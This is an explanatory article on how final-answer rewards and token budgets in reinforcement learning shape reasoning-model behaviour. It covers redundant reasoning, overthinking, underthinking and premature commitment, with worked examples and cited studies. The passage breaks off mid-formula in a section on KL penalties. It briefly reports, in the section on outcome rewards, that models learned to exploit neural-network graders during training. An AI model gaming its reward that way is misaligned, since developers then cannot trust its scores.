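# Redundant reasoning, overthinking and premature answers in models trained on final-answer rewards

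## How reasoning models are trained on final answers, and what a token budget is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a mathematics problem, it may write pages of calculations, checks and fresh starts before a one-line answer. Many developers teach models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In a widely used version of this training, the score depends only on the final answer.

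Researchers have linked two failures to training on final answers and to attempts to make it more efficient. Some models keep reasoning long after it has stopped helping, while others, under pressure to be brief, settle on an answer too soon. Unnecessary reasoning uses computing time and keeps the user waiting. A model that reaches its length limit before it answers, or answers before it has worked the problem through, is unreliable on problems it could have solved.

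### Tokens, traces and the outcome reward

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a word. The model produces one token at a time, based on the question and everything written so far. The reasoning trace is the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes the trace as an intermediate response in which the model works through a task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean that these models reason as people do.

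The running example is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Fifty of the 100 numbers are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5, but 10 are divisible by both, so 60 are divisible by at least one and 40 remain. Forgetting the overlap gives 100 − 70 = 30. In its reasoning trace, a model might get 30, correct for the overlap to get 40, and then confirm 40 another way, by noting that the qualifying numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which is four in every ten.

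An outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, usually 1 or 0. Here a program compares the model's answer with 40. The best-documented large example is R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had to give mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check them. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to responses that enclosed the reasoning in the right markers. The total was therefore not a pure outcome reward, but neither part depended on the quality or length of the reasoning. The team did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning because they had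 seen models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs.

Training on this sparse signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer during training.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

R1-Zero's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO does without it and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. For each problem it goes through five steps:

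1. Sample a group of rollouts. A rollout is one complete response, trace and answer together.
2. Score each rollout 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The quotient is the rollout's advantage.
5. Apply that one advantage to every token of the rollout.

The advantage of rollout *i* is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*), where *r* stands for the group's rewards. Suppose a model attempts the running problem four times and gets it right twice.

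| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 40 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 30 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 60 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the average squared difference is 0.25 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared differences by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size would shrink the advantages to about ±0.87 without changing their signs.

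Groups in actual training are larger. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 rollouts per question, and Guo and colleagues sampled 16 for each of 32 questions at every training step.

The advantage measures success relative to the group. If only one of the four rollouts had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each failure about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantage. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores answers +1 or −1, and two right and two wrong still give advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling until each batch holds only problems with both right and wrong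 answers.

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely, within a limit on the size of each update. Raschka notes that the reasoning trace plays no part in the reward, but the update still applies to every token of the trace. If rollout A gives 30, corrects it to 40 and then checks the last digits, all of that text receives the same +1. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but the outcome version gives each rollout only one score.

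### Training budgets, deployment budgets and truncation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rollout ends when the model produces a special end token or uses up its token budget. The training budget is the largest number of tokens a rollout may use during training, and it has grown quickly. The DeepSeekMath team allowed 1,024 tokens and the DAPO team 20,480. Guo and colleagues allowed 32,768 for the first 8,200 steps of R1-Zero's training and 65,536 after that, and both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit rose. A careful solution to the running problem fits in a few hundred tokens, while hard competition problems can need many thousands, but developers usually set one limit for all problems.

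Truncation means cutting off a response when it reaches its token budget. Because the answer comes after the trace, a truncated rollout normally contains no final answer and gets the same reward as a wrong one. Suppose a fifth rollout correctly counts the 60 numbers divisible by 2 or 5 but reaches its budget before subtracting 60 from 100 to get 40. Its reward is 0, the same as for the rollout that answered 30, and training makes everything in it less likely, including the correct counting.

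The DAPO team regarded penalties on truncated rollouts as noise in the training signal. When they left these rollouts out of the update, their model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36. But in the later *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the benefit shrank as the token budget in training grew, and had nearly disappeared at about 24,000 tokens. In the last stage of mathematics training, the model trained with the penalty scored higher than the one trained without it in all eight reported comparisons.

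*EasyPPO* (2026) tested excluding truncated rollouts from all updates in experiments with PPO. Rewards rose among the rollouts that finished, but the share of rollouts that hit the limit climbed towards 100%. Excluding truncated rollouts improves the score when the model finishes, but does not directly train it to finish. Giving truncated rollouts a reward of 0 is crude, but it does discourage running past the limit. It does not penalize a correct rollout that stops just short of the limit.

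The deployment budget is the number of tokens the model may use when someone uses it, and it can differ from the training budget. A company may lower it to save money, or a user may need a reply within seconds. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the user set a limit on reasoning. Other developers offer coarser control. Raschka counts five or six settings of reasoning effort for each of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

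Truncating a model's reasoning at the time of use directly lowers accuracy. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models under a fixed token limit often lowered scores on three of six datasets, mainly, the paper suggests, because the models used up their tokens before reaching an answer. Removing the limit does not solve the problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two small Qwen models never finished reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts. Running them without a cap took a lot of compute and gave scores near zero, so the evaluation used a budget of about 32,000 tokens. The report has no firm explanation, but suggests that the smallest models may have received too little reinforcement learning, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. If so, some cases of unending reasoning are caused by too little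 of this training rather than by its reward.

### Forced answers

To find out whether a stretch of reasoning was needed, researchers have to know what the model would have answered without it. They usually test this with a forced answer, which is the answer a model gives when its reasoning is cut off at a chosen point. They add the marker that normally closes the reasoning, often with a sentence asking for the best answer so far, and let the model write only the answer.

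The user-set limit in Qwen3 works the same way. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to give the solution now because time is short. The Qwen team did not explicitly train the models to answer from unfinished reasoning. The ability appeared after they trained a single model on examples both with and without reasoning.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used this procedure to measure accuracy at different points in a trace. They cut traces at words that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then sampled several immediate answers at each cut and took a majority vote. Forced-answer accuracy is the probability that the forced answer at a given point is correct. In the running example, a cut straight after the first result would probably yield 30, and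 a cut after the correction would probably yield 40. A cut after the last-digit check would yield 40 again, so the check would have added tokens without improving accuracy.

A model can be made to answer partway through its reasoning without changing the main trace. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) opens a side branch every 512 tokens, closes the reasoning there and allows at most 48 tokens for a boxed answer, while the main trace continues unchanged. One trace can therefore replace separate runs at many token budgets. With the same random seed, a model on a budget of 512 tokens would have written the same first 512 tokens, so the forced answer at that point is the one it would have given under that budget, provided the reasoning is closed in the same way. *ThinkJev* (2026) reads each trace at 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and again at its end.

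Forcing an answer introduces some error. When a truncated trace gave an answer without the forcing text, Zhou and colleagues compared it with the forced answer, and the two were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. A more awkward problem, described in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026), is that inserting the closing marker does not always end the reasoning. The model may keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer, so the forced answer then reflects more reasoning than the cut suggests. A tight limit such as 48 tokens leaves little room for that.

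### The two claims

One claim is that an outcome reward, combined with a training budget much longer than a typical solution, permits or even encourages redundant reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not change the chance of a correct answer. To show that the reward permits redundancy, it is enough to show that it does not penalise extra tokens, but showing that training encourages it requires evidence that something actively favours longer traces. The behaviour's existence is not in dispute, since Guo and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, still reasons excessively on some simple questions.

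The other claim is that the remedy, pressure to finish early, can cause premature commitment. This happens when the model settles on an answer even though reasoning it could still have done would have raised the chance of a correct one. The pressure can come from cutting the reasoning off or from rewarding short answers. In the running problem, a model that stops at 30 would be committing prematurely.

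Qu and colleagues made both claims in March 2025, when arguing for a method that also rewards progress within the trace. They said that models reason redundantly on problems whose typical solution is much shorter than the training budget, and that models may commit too early on complex problems, where they may need to try several approaches. They added that a model trained with a large budget may fail to finish under a smaller one, even when the smaller one is enough to solve the problem.

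## Redundancy, overthinking and premature commitment defined and told apart

Forcing a model to answer at many points along one reasoning trace gives a curve of answer accuracy against reasoning tokens. Redundancy is a stretch where the curve stays flat, and harmful overthinking is a stretch where it falls. Premature commitment is stopping before a rise that the model still had enough tokens to reach. "Overthinking" alone covers everything the model writes after reasoning has stopped helping, whether accuracy then stays flat or falls.

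### A recorded trace

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) recorded such a curve for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, a study of rules for ending reasoning early. The model had to work out how old Allen will be in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The ratio has 18 parts in total, so each part is 9 years, Allen is 99 now and the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers forced an answer at seven points along the way.

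| Tokens of reasoning | Forced answer | Correct? | Tokens still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | no | 1,060 |
| 128 | 99 | no | 932 |
| 256 | 112 | no | 804 |
| 384 | 119 | no | 676 |
| 512 | 109 | yes | 548 |
| 768 | 109 | yes | 292 |
| 1,024 | 109 | yes | 36 |

Each point has a single forced answer, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1. Accuracy is 0 up to 384 tokens and 1 from 512 on, so the correct answer became available between those two points. Stopping at 256 tokens with the answer 112 would have been premature commitment if the budget allowed 512 tokens, but not if it allowed only 300, because this trace did not lead to the correct answer, 109, within 300 tokens.

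The curve is as flat before the rise as after it, but the opening 384 tokens were probably not redundant. The first forced answer, 99, is Allen's present age, so the model already had the ratio right but had left out the ten years. Its answer then changed to 112 and 119 before settling. Accuracy did not reflect these changes, though the later success may well have depended on them. A flat stretch is clearly redundant only when no rise follows, or when the rise would still come without the stretch. The second case can only be tested with a new run.

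For this reason Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, start counting at the peak. They cut each trace into steps of about 256 tokens, sample 16 answers at every boundary, and find the earliest point with the highest accuracy. Write *L*(*k*) for the tokens up to step *k*, *P*(*k*) for the accuracy there, *k*\* for the peak and *n* for the last step. They then compute two numbers:

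- overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*)/*L*(*n*), the share of tokens that come after the peak;
- accuracy degradation = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*), the accuracy lost between the peak and the end.

The ages trace has an overthinking ratio of 1 − 512/1,060, or 52%, and an accuracy degradation of zero. Across 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between overthinking ratio and accuracy degradation was −0.33, so a high ratio is a poor guide to whether accuracy falls.

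*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction with single answers. It calls the reasoning after the first correct forced answer verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong. Reasoning that leads the model to a wrong answer partway through does not count as harmful if the model recovers by the end.

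An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports ignoring such dips. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model held a correct answer, they inserted a sentence stating a wrong one. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

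An accuracy curve averaged over many problems has to include the same traces at every point. Suppose four traces are running, three with correct answers, and two of the correct ones finish. Accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

### Waste in hindsight and waste the model could have foreseen

Judged against the answer key, the second half of the ages trace was wasted, because another 548 tokens left the answer at 109. But the model had no key to check 109 against. The forced answer had been 109 twice in a row at 768 tokens, but it had also been 99 twice in a row at 128 tokens, so a rule that stopped at two matching answers would have stopped there with the wrong one.

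To decide whether a model should keep reasoning at any point, Zhou and colleagues compare the probability that its current answer is correct with the probability that its answer will be correct if it continues. They call the first probability "commitment", which here does not mean settling on an answer too soon. Continuing is worthwhile when it raises the probability of a correct answer enough to justify the extra tokens.

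Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the answer 109 has an 80% chance of being right, given everything written by token 512, and a 548-token check would raise that to 95%. Over a hundred such problems, the checks would use 54,800 tokens and gain 15 correct answers, or about 3,650 tokens for each one gained. Most of the checks would change nothing and would look like waste afterwards. If the check instead raised the chance only from 99.5% to 99.6%, each extra correct answer would take 548,000 tokens, and the waste would be foreseeable before the check began.

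So one trace can reveal waste in hindsight, but showing that the waste was foreseeable takes more evidence, either repeated continuations from the same point or a signal available at the time that predicts the answer won't change. In the ages problem, some of the waste in the second half was probably foreseeable, because a model can check in one line that Allen's 99 and Darrell's 63 add up to 162.

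Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, define answer emergence as the earliest point in a trace from which the correct answer can be extracted. They scan the trace sentence by sentence until a program finds the correct answer. They too avoid assuming that everything after this point is redundant, since the answer may first appear inside an unfinished calculation or as a provisional statement.

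### Length and the early efficiency measures

Many researchers have used length as a stand-in for redundancy. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), for example, initially defines overthinking by how much text the model generates. But even a short trace can be mostly redundant, and a long one can be useful throughout if its curve keeps rising. *Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that length does not show what the model is doing, yet it also treats a fall in accuracy with length as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. It pools 960 traces from 30 AIME problems, and harder problems tend to produce both longer traces and more errors, so accuracy could fall with length even if every token helped.

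In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the waste, in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3, it produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was already correct and took 39 tokens. The paper proposed two measures, each averaged over a test set.

Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens up to and including the first correct answer, or zero if no correct answer appears:

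*ξ*ₒ = (1/*N*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *T̂*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of problems, *T*ᵢ is the length of response *i*, and *T̂*ᵢ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer. The term *σ*ᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the problem 2 + 3, the score is 39/901, or 4.3%.

Process efficiency is the share of tokens that belong to solutions using a new strategy. Another model sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, including counting objects, subtracting to check, and switching to other numeral systems. Only the first solution with each strategy counts as new, and those seven solutions contain 323 of the 901 tokens, or 35.8%.

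Both measures can give odd results. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, outcome efficiency ranks Llama-3.3-70B above the much more accurate DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 96.4% accuracy with an outcome efficiency of 51.0%, while Llama, a conventional model that writes one solution and stops, scored 75.4% on both. Under process efficiency, rewriting 2 + 3 in another numeral system counts toward the score, but redoing a hard calculation by the same method does not, even though redoing it is more likely to catch a mistake. Outcome efficiency also depends on when the model writes down an answer, which may be later than when it could have answered correctly if forced to.

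The same study gives good evidence that redundancy can fall as length rises. As MATH500 problems got harder, responses got longer but contained fewer complete solutions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, and QwQ's average fell from 3.7 to 3.0.

### Underthinking, which can fill a very long trace

In January 2025 several of the same researchers described what looks like the opposite fault. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, defines "underthinking" as abandoning a promising line of reasoning before it has led anywhere. Its main example is a 7,681-token QwQ response that tries 25 separate approaches. In the first, the model correctly recognised two equations as ellipses, a sound start, but it dropped that approach after 411 tokens, wrote some 7,270 more and ended with a guess.

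Their underthinking score covers only wrong responses. It is the share of a response's tokens that come after the first promising line of thought, so the ellipse response scores 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. A wrong response with no promising line of thought scores zero, because they assume the model did not understand the problem at all.

The score depends heavily on how one judges whether a line of reasoning was promising. Wang and colleagues showed each line to two other reasoning models, together with the correct answer, and counted it as promising if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. In a test on 90 final lines whose outcome was known, this procedure was right about 82% of the time. But a judge that has seen the answer may still find a path that the original model could not have followed. An intervention provides better evidence. When the researchers made QwQ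 less likely to produce words that open a new line, its accuracy rose on all the test sets without retraining, so at least some of the abandoned lines had been worth pursuing.

Underthinking differs from stopping early because the model abandons an approach but keeps reasoning. The forced-answer curve of the ellipse trace could be flat near zero for all 7,681 tokens, since no line of reasoning reached an answer. The curve would have risen on a different trace, the one the model would have written if it had stayed with the ellipses. A larger budget would not help much if the model used it to switch approaches again.

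"Premature commitment" has another meaning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies the term when a wrong option becomes the model's top choice by the midpoint of the trace and remains so to the end, which happened in 33.8% of the errors of one model that reasons about images. In these cases the model kept reasoning instead of stopping early, but without changing its choice, so the second half of the curve is flat and low.

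### Guesses, flawed reasoning and hopeless problems

A method that dates success from the first correct forced answer can mistake a lucky guess for success and class all the reasoning after it as overthinking. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions with open answers (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Guesswork is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though it may account for part of the multiple-choice figure.

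Guan and colleagues sample many answers at each point, so a blind guess on a four-option question shows up as 25% accuracy instead of a success. A smaller bias remains, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true peak and therefore the fall that follows. If premature commitment is defined by the chance of being correct, a model that stops on a lucky guess has committed prematurely even though its answer is right, because it had a one-in-four chance and could have had a better one by continuing.

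A correct answer can also come out of wrong reasoning. In the problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a model might take the 50 even numbers, remove the 10 divisible by 5 and answer 40. It has counted the wrong numbers and got the right total. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases into six types:

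- generalising from a few examples;
- errors that happen not to affect the answer;
- steps taken without checking that they are allowed;
- unproved assumptions that turn out to hold;
- numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4;
- "miracle steps", where the correct result appears with no derivation.

The curve measures only whether reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer, so flawed reasoning can count as useful and sound reasoning as redundant. Miracle steps suggest that some derivations contribute little to the answer. The researchers told the model to answer without reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the answers. However, an answer can be among the 64 likeliest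 without being the one the model would give if forced to answer, so the written reasoning may still have helped the model choose.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, describe a related pattern, premature confidence, in which a model's forced answers agree with its final answer from the start. Among correct answers to a set of common-sense questions, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces contained a logical flaw, compared with 3.7% of those where agreement built up gradually. Premature confidence differs from premature commitment because it includes cases where more reasoning would not help. For example, any competent model is sure from the start that 2 + 3 is 5.

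If a problem is beyond the model, the curve stays at the bottom however long the model reasons. Every token is then redundant and no stop is premature, so giving up is sensible. On mathematics problems, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) identified responses that never converge on an answer, even with extra tokens. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after 150 tokens helped predict which responses would fail this way, so some of this waste is foreseeable in principle.

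Models can be slow to give up. In *TopoBench* (2026), a test built on hard spatial puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 openly gave up in 464 of 900 attempts. It did so after 42,425 tokens on average, and never before 22,305, while its correct answers averaged 21,801 tokens.

### Puzzles on which models reason less

The hardest case to classify comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to about zero. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, but near the point of collapse it began to shrink, even though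 the models had mostly used well under half of their 64,000 tokens. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When a model stops reasoning early on the hardest problems with token budget left, it looks like premature commitment. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the test was at fault. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the original experiments included such cases and scored every attempt at them as a failure. The correct answer in those cases is that no solution exists, so a model succeeds by reporting this but not by stopping without an answer.

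Lawsen pointed to the length of the answer as a reason models fail on the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. He conceded that accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that the models misjudge how many tokens they can use. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

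In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A model that was only abbreviating would write correct moves until it stopped. The River Crossing results also suggest that the models were not only abbreviating, since accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

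Two later experiments also count against output limits as the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and reported no truncation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Its tokens per request rose while the puzzle was manageable and then dropped. The researchers interpreted this drop as implicit recognition that the task was out of reach. But models do not always cut their reasoning short when a puzzle is too hard for them. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in dialogue, they also failed, but their token use stayed high as they moved disks back and forth.

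Whether the shrinking traces count as premature commitment depends on what would have happened if the models had kept reasoning, and none of these experiments extended a trace past the point where the model stopped. Indirect evidence suggests that more reasoning of the same kind would have gained little, since Shojaee and colleagues found that neither extra attempts nor a written-out algorithm prevented the collapse. If accuracy would have stayed at zero however long the models reasoned, stopping saved tokens. But the models could have written a program instead, so whether they committed too early also depends on whether a program would have counted as an answer.

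## Why a reward for the final answer puts no price on length

An outcome reward would give the ages trace a score of 1, and would have given it the same score if the model had stopped at token 512, when it could already answer correctly. Qu and colleagues start from this equality when they argue that outcome-reward training leaves models wasteful. Their argument needs three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

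1. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.
2. The training budget is well above the typical solution length, so a longer trace seldom loses its reward to truncation.
3. Extra reasoning seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one.

If all three hold for a problem, a short correct trace and a long one earn the same reward and, in GRPO, the same advantage, so the training objective does not favour the short one.

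Token limits are often well above the average response length. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, responses in the Light-R1 project settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and DAPO's settled at about 5,000 under a limit more than three times that. But responses to hard problems can be much longer than average. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small DeepSeek model exceeded 8,192 tokens in over 75% of its responses to AIME problems, but in only 15% of those to MATH500. The same limit can be generous for one problem and tight for another, so the argument has to be applied to each problem separately.

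Qu and colleagues warn that this missing incentive may cause a model trained on a generous budget to run out of tokens under a smaller one. The model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* reports scores consistent with this for a larger model in the same family, which was trained on programming problems with a final budget of 32,000 tokens. The larger model solved 57.9% of a set of test problems with 32,000 tokens and 45.6% with 16,000. The developers excluded truncated rollouts from the updates, which removed one pressure to finish. The scores don't show how many of the lost problems could have been solved within 16,000 tokens.

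### Indifference is weaker than encouragement

Qu and colleagues write that training with a final-answer reward "would encourage redundancy", but the reason they give is that it provides no incentive to be brief. That supports only the weaker claim that such training allows redundancy. If the reward doesn't depend on length, length may stay the same, or it may rise or fall as a side effect of something else.

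*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often shortens responses even without a length penalty, especially early in training. Wrong responses tend to be much longer than right ones. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. As training replaces wrong answers with right ones, the average length can therefore fall even if correct responses get no shorter. Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, so the effect on any single problem is probably smaller.

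Length can also climb until it hurts accuracy. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), two models trained with a plain outcome reward wrote longer and longer traces until they reached the 16,000-token limit, and training accuracy then fell because so many traces exceeded the limit. But when Qu and colleagues trained a different model with GRPO and a similar limit, the average length rose at first and then fluctuated around 5,000 tokens.

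Both experiments rewarded only correct answers, so something else must explain why length grew in one and not in the other. The cause could be the starting model, the training problems or the algorithm, which can have its own length bias. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) attributes redundancy to another cause, reasoning words that models come to use too readily on trivial problems during training. GRPO learns nothing directly from a problem whose rollouts are all correct, so this habit probably spread from harder problems, where it was useful.

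### When another check pays

An invented example shows what an outcome reward does favour. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right after 500 tokens. It can then run a check that takes 300 tokens, repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 0.5% of right ones. After one check its accuracy is

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.9155, or 91.55%.

If every further check repairs and spoils answers at the same rates, accuracy continues to rise, by less each time.

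| Checks | Tokens | Accuracy | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 90.00% | – |
| 1 | 800 | 91.55% | 1.55 points |
| 2 | 1,100 | 92.78% | 1.23 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 95.16% | 0.62 points |
| 10 | 3,500 | 96.80% | 0.20 points |

Ten checks make the response seven times as long. The expected outcome reward is still highest with all ten, because each check raises accuracy and the reward doesn't penalise length. Further checks would bring accuracy closer to 97.6% but never above it. A user who pays for every token might well prefer to stop after two.

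Checking raises the expected reward only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. If the first check spoiled more than about 2.2% of right answers, it would lower accuracy, because it would spoil more than the 2 in 100 answers that it repairs. On a problem that the model already gets right 99.9% of the time, even the original check would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. Extra text leaves the expected reward unchanged only if it neither repairs nor spoils answers, as with a second look at 2 + 3.

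In practice, these cases would be hard to tell apart during training. The tenth check gains 0.2 points, and it would take about 16,000 rollouts with nine checks and another 16,000 with ten to bring the standard error down to the size of that gain. Real gains probably fade faster than in the table, because an error that has survived one check is more likely to survive the next. The reward therefore provides almost no signal for or against late checks, and a small bias from another source could determine whether the model makes them.

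### Discounting later rewards

Correctness is no longer all that counts if a later reward is worth less than an earlier one. The standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is with a discount factor γ, set slightly below 1, which multiplies the reward once for every step before it arrives. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) apply this discount to reasoning tokens. A correct answer after *K* reasoning tokens earns γᴷ instead of 1, and a wrong one still earns 0.

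In the example, with a γ of 0.9999, each 300-token check reduces the reward by about 3%. The first check raises accuracy by only 1.7% in relative terms, so the best policy is to answer at once, with 90% accuracy. With a γ of 0.99999, a discount one-tenth as large, each check reduces the reward by only 0.3%. The best policy is then to make eight checks, and accuracy reaches 96.4% after 2,900 tokens.

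Ayoub and colleagues proved that a mild enough discount costs no accuracy. Let *p* be the chance of success and *L* the average length of a successful response. For γ close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

*p* × [1 − (1 − γ)(*L* − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the second factor does too, so even a small advantage in *p* outweighs any reduction in *L*, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. A policy that remains the best for every γ close enough to 1 therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model and the problem. If the budget in the example allows ten checks, γ must be above about 0.999993 for the best policy to make all ten.

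The researchers then trained four models with GRPO, with and without a discount. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the discount shortened one Qwen model's responses from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, responses shortened from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. This fits the indifference argument, since training without a discount had left text in the responses that the model didn't need. However, the researchers chose the discount that gave the shortest responses without hurting training accuracy, and some of the discounted runs used more rollouts to make up for their shorter traces. These were also conventional models writing a few hundred tokens, so the share of unneeded text may be different in very long traces.

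Stronger discounts lowered accuracy. When the discount also covered the final answer, the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* describes another side effect, in a set-up where the discount reduces the credit given to tokens far from the answer. The model switched approaches more often, abandoned those that did not work immediately, and performed worse.

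### Staying close to the starting model

Many training recipes subtract a penalty when the model departs from a reference model, usually a copy from before training. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. With such a penalty the objective is no longer indifferent between two correct traces. If π₀ is the reference model, *r* the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximizes the objective gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

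π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

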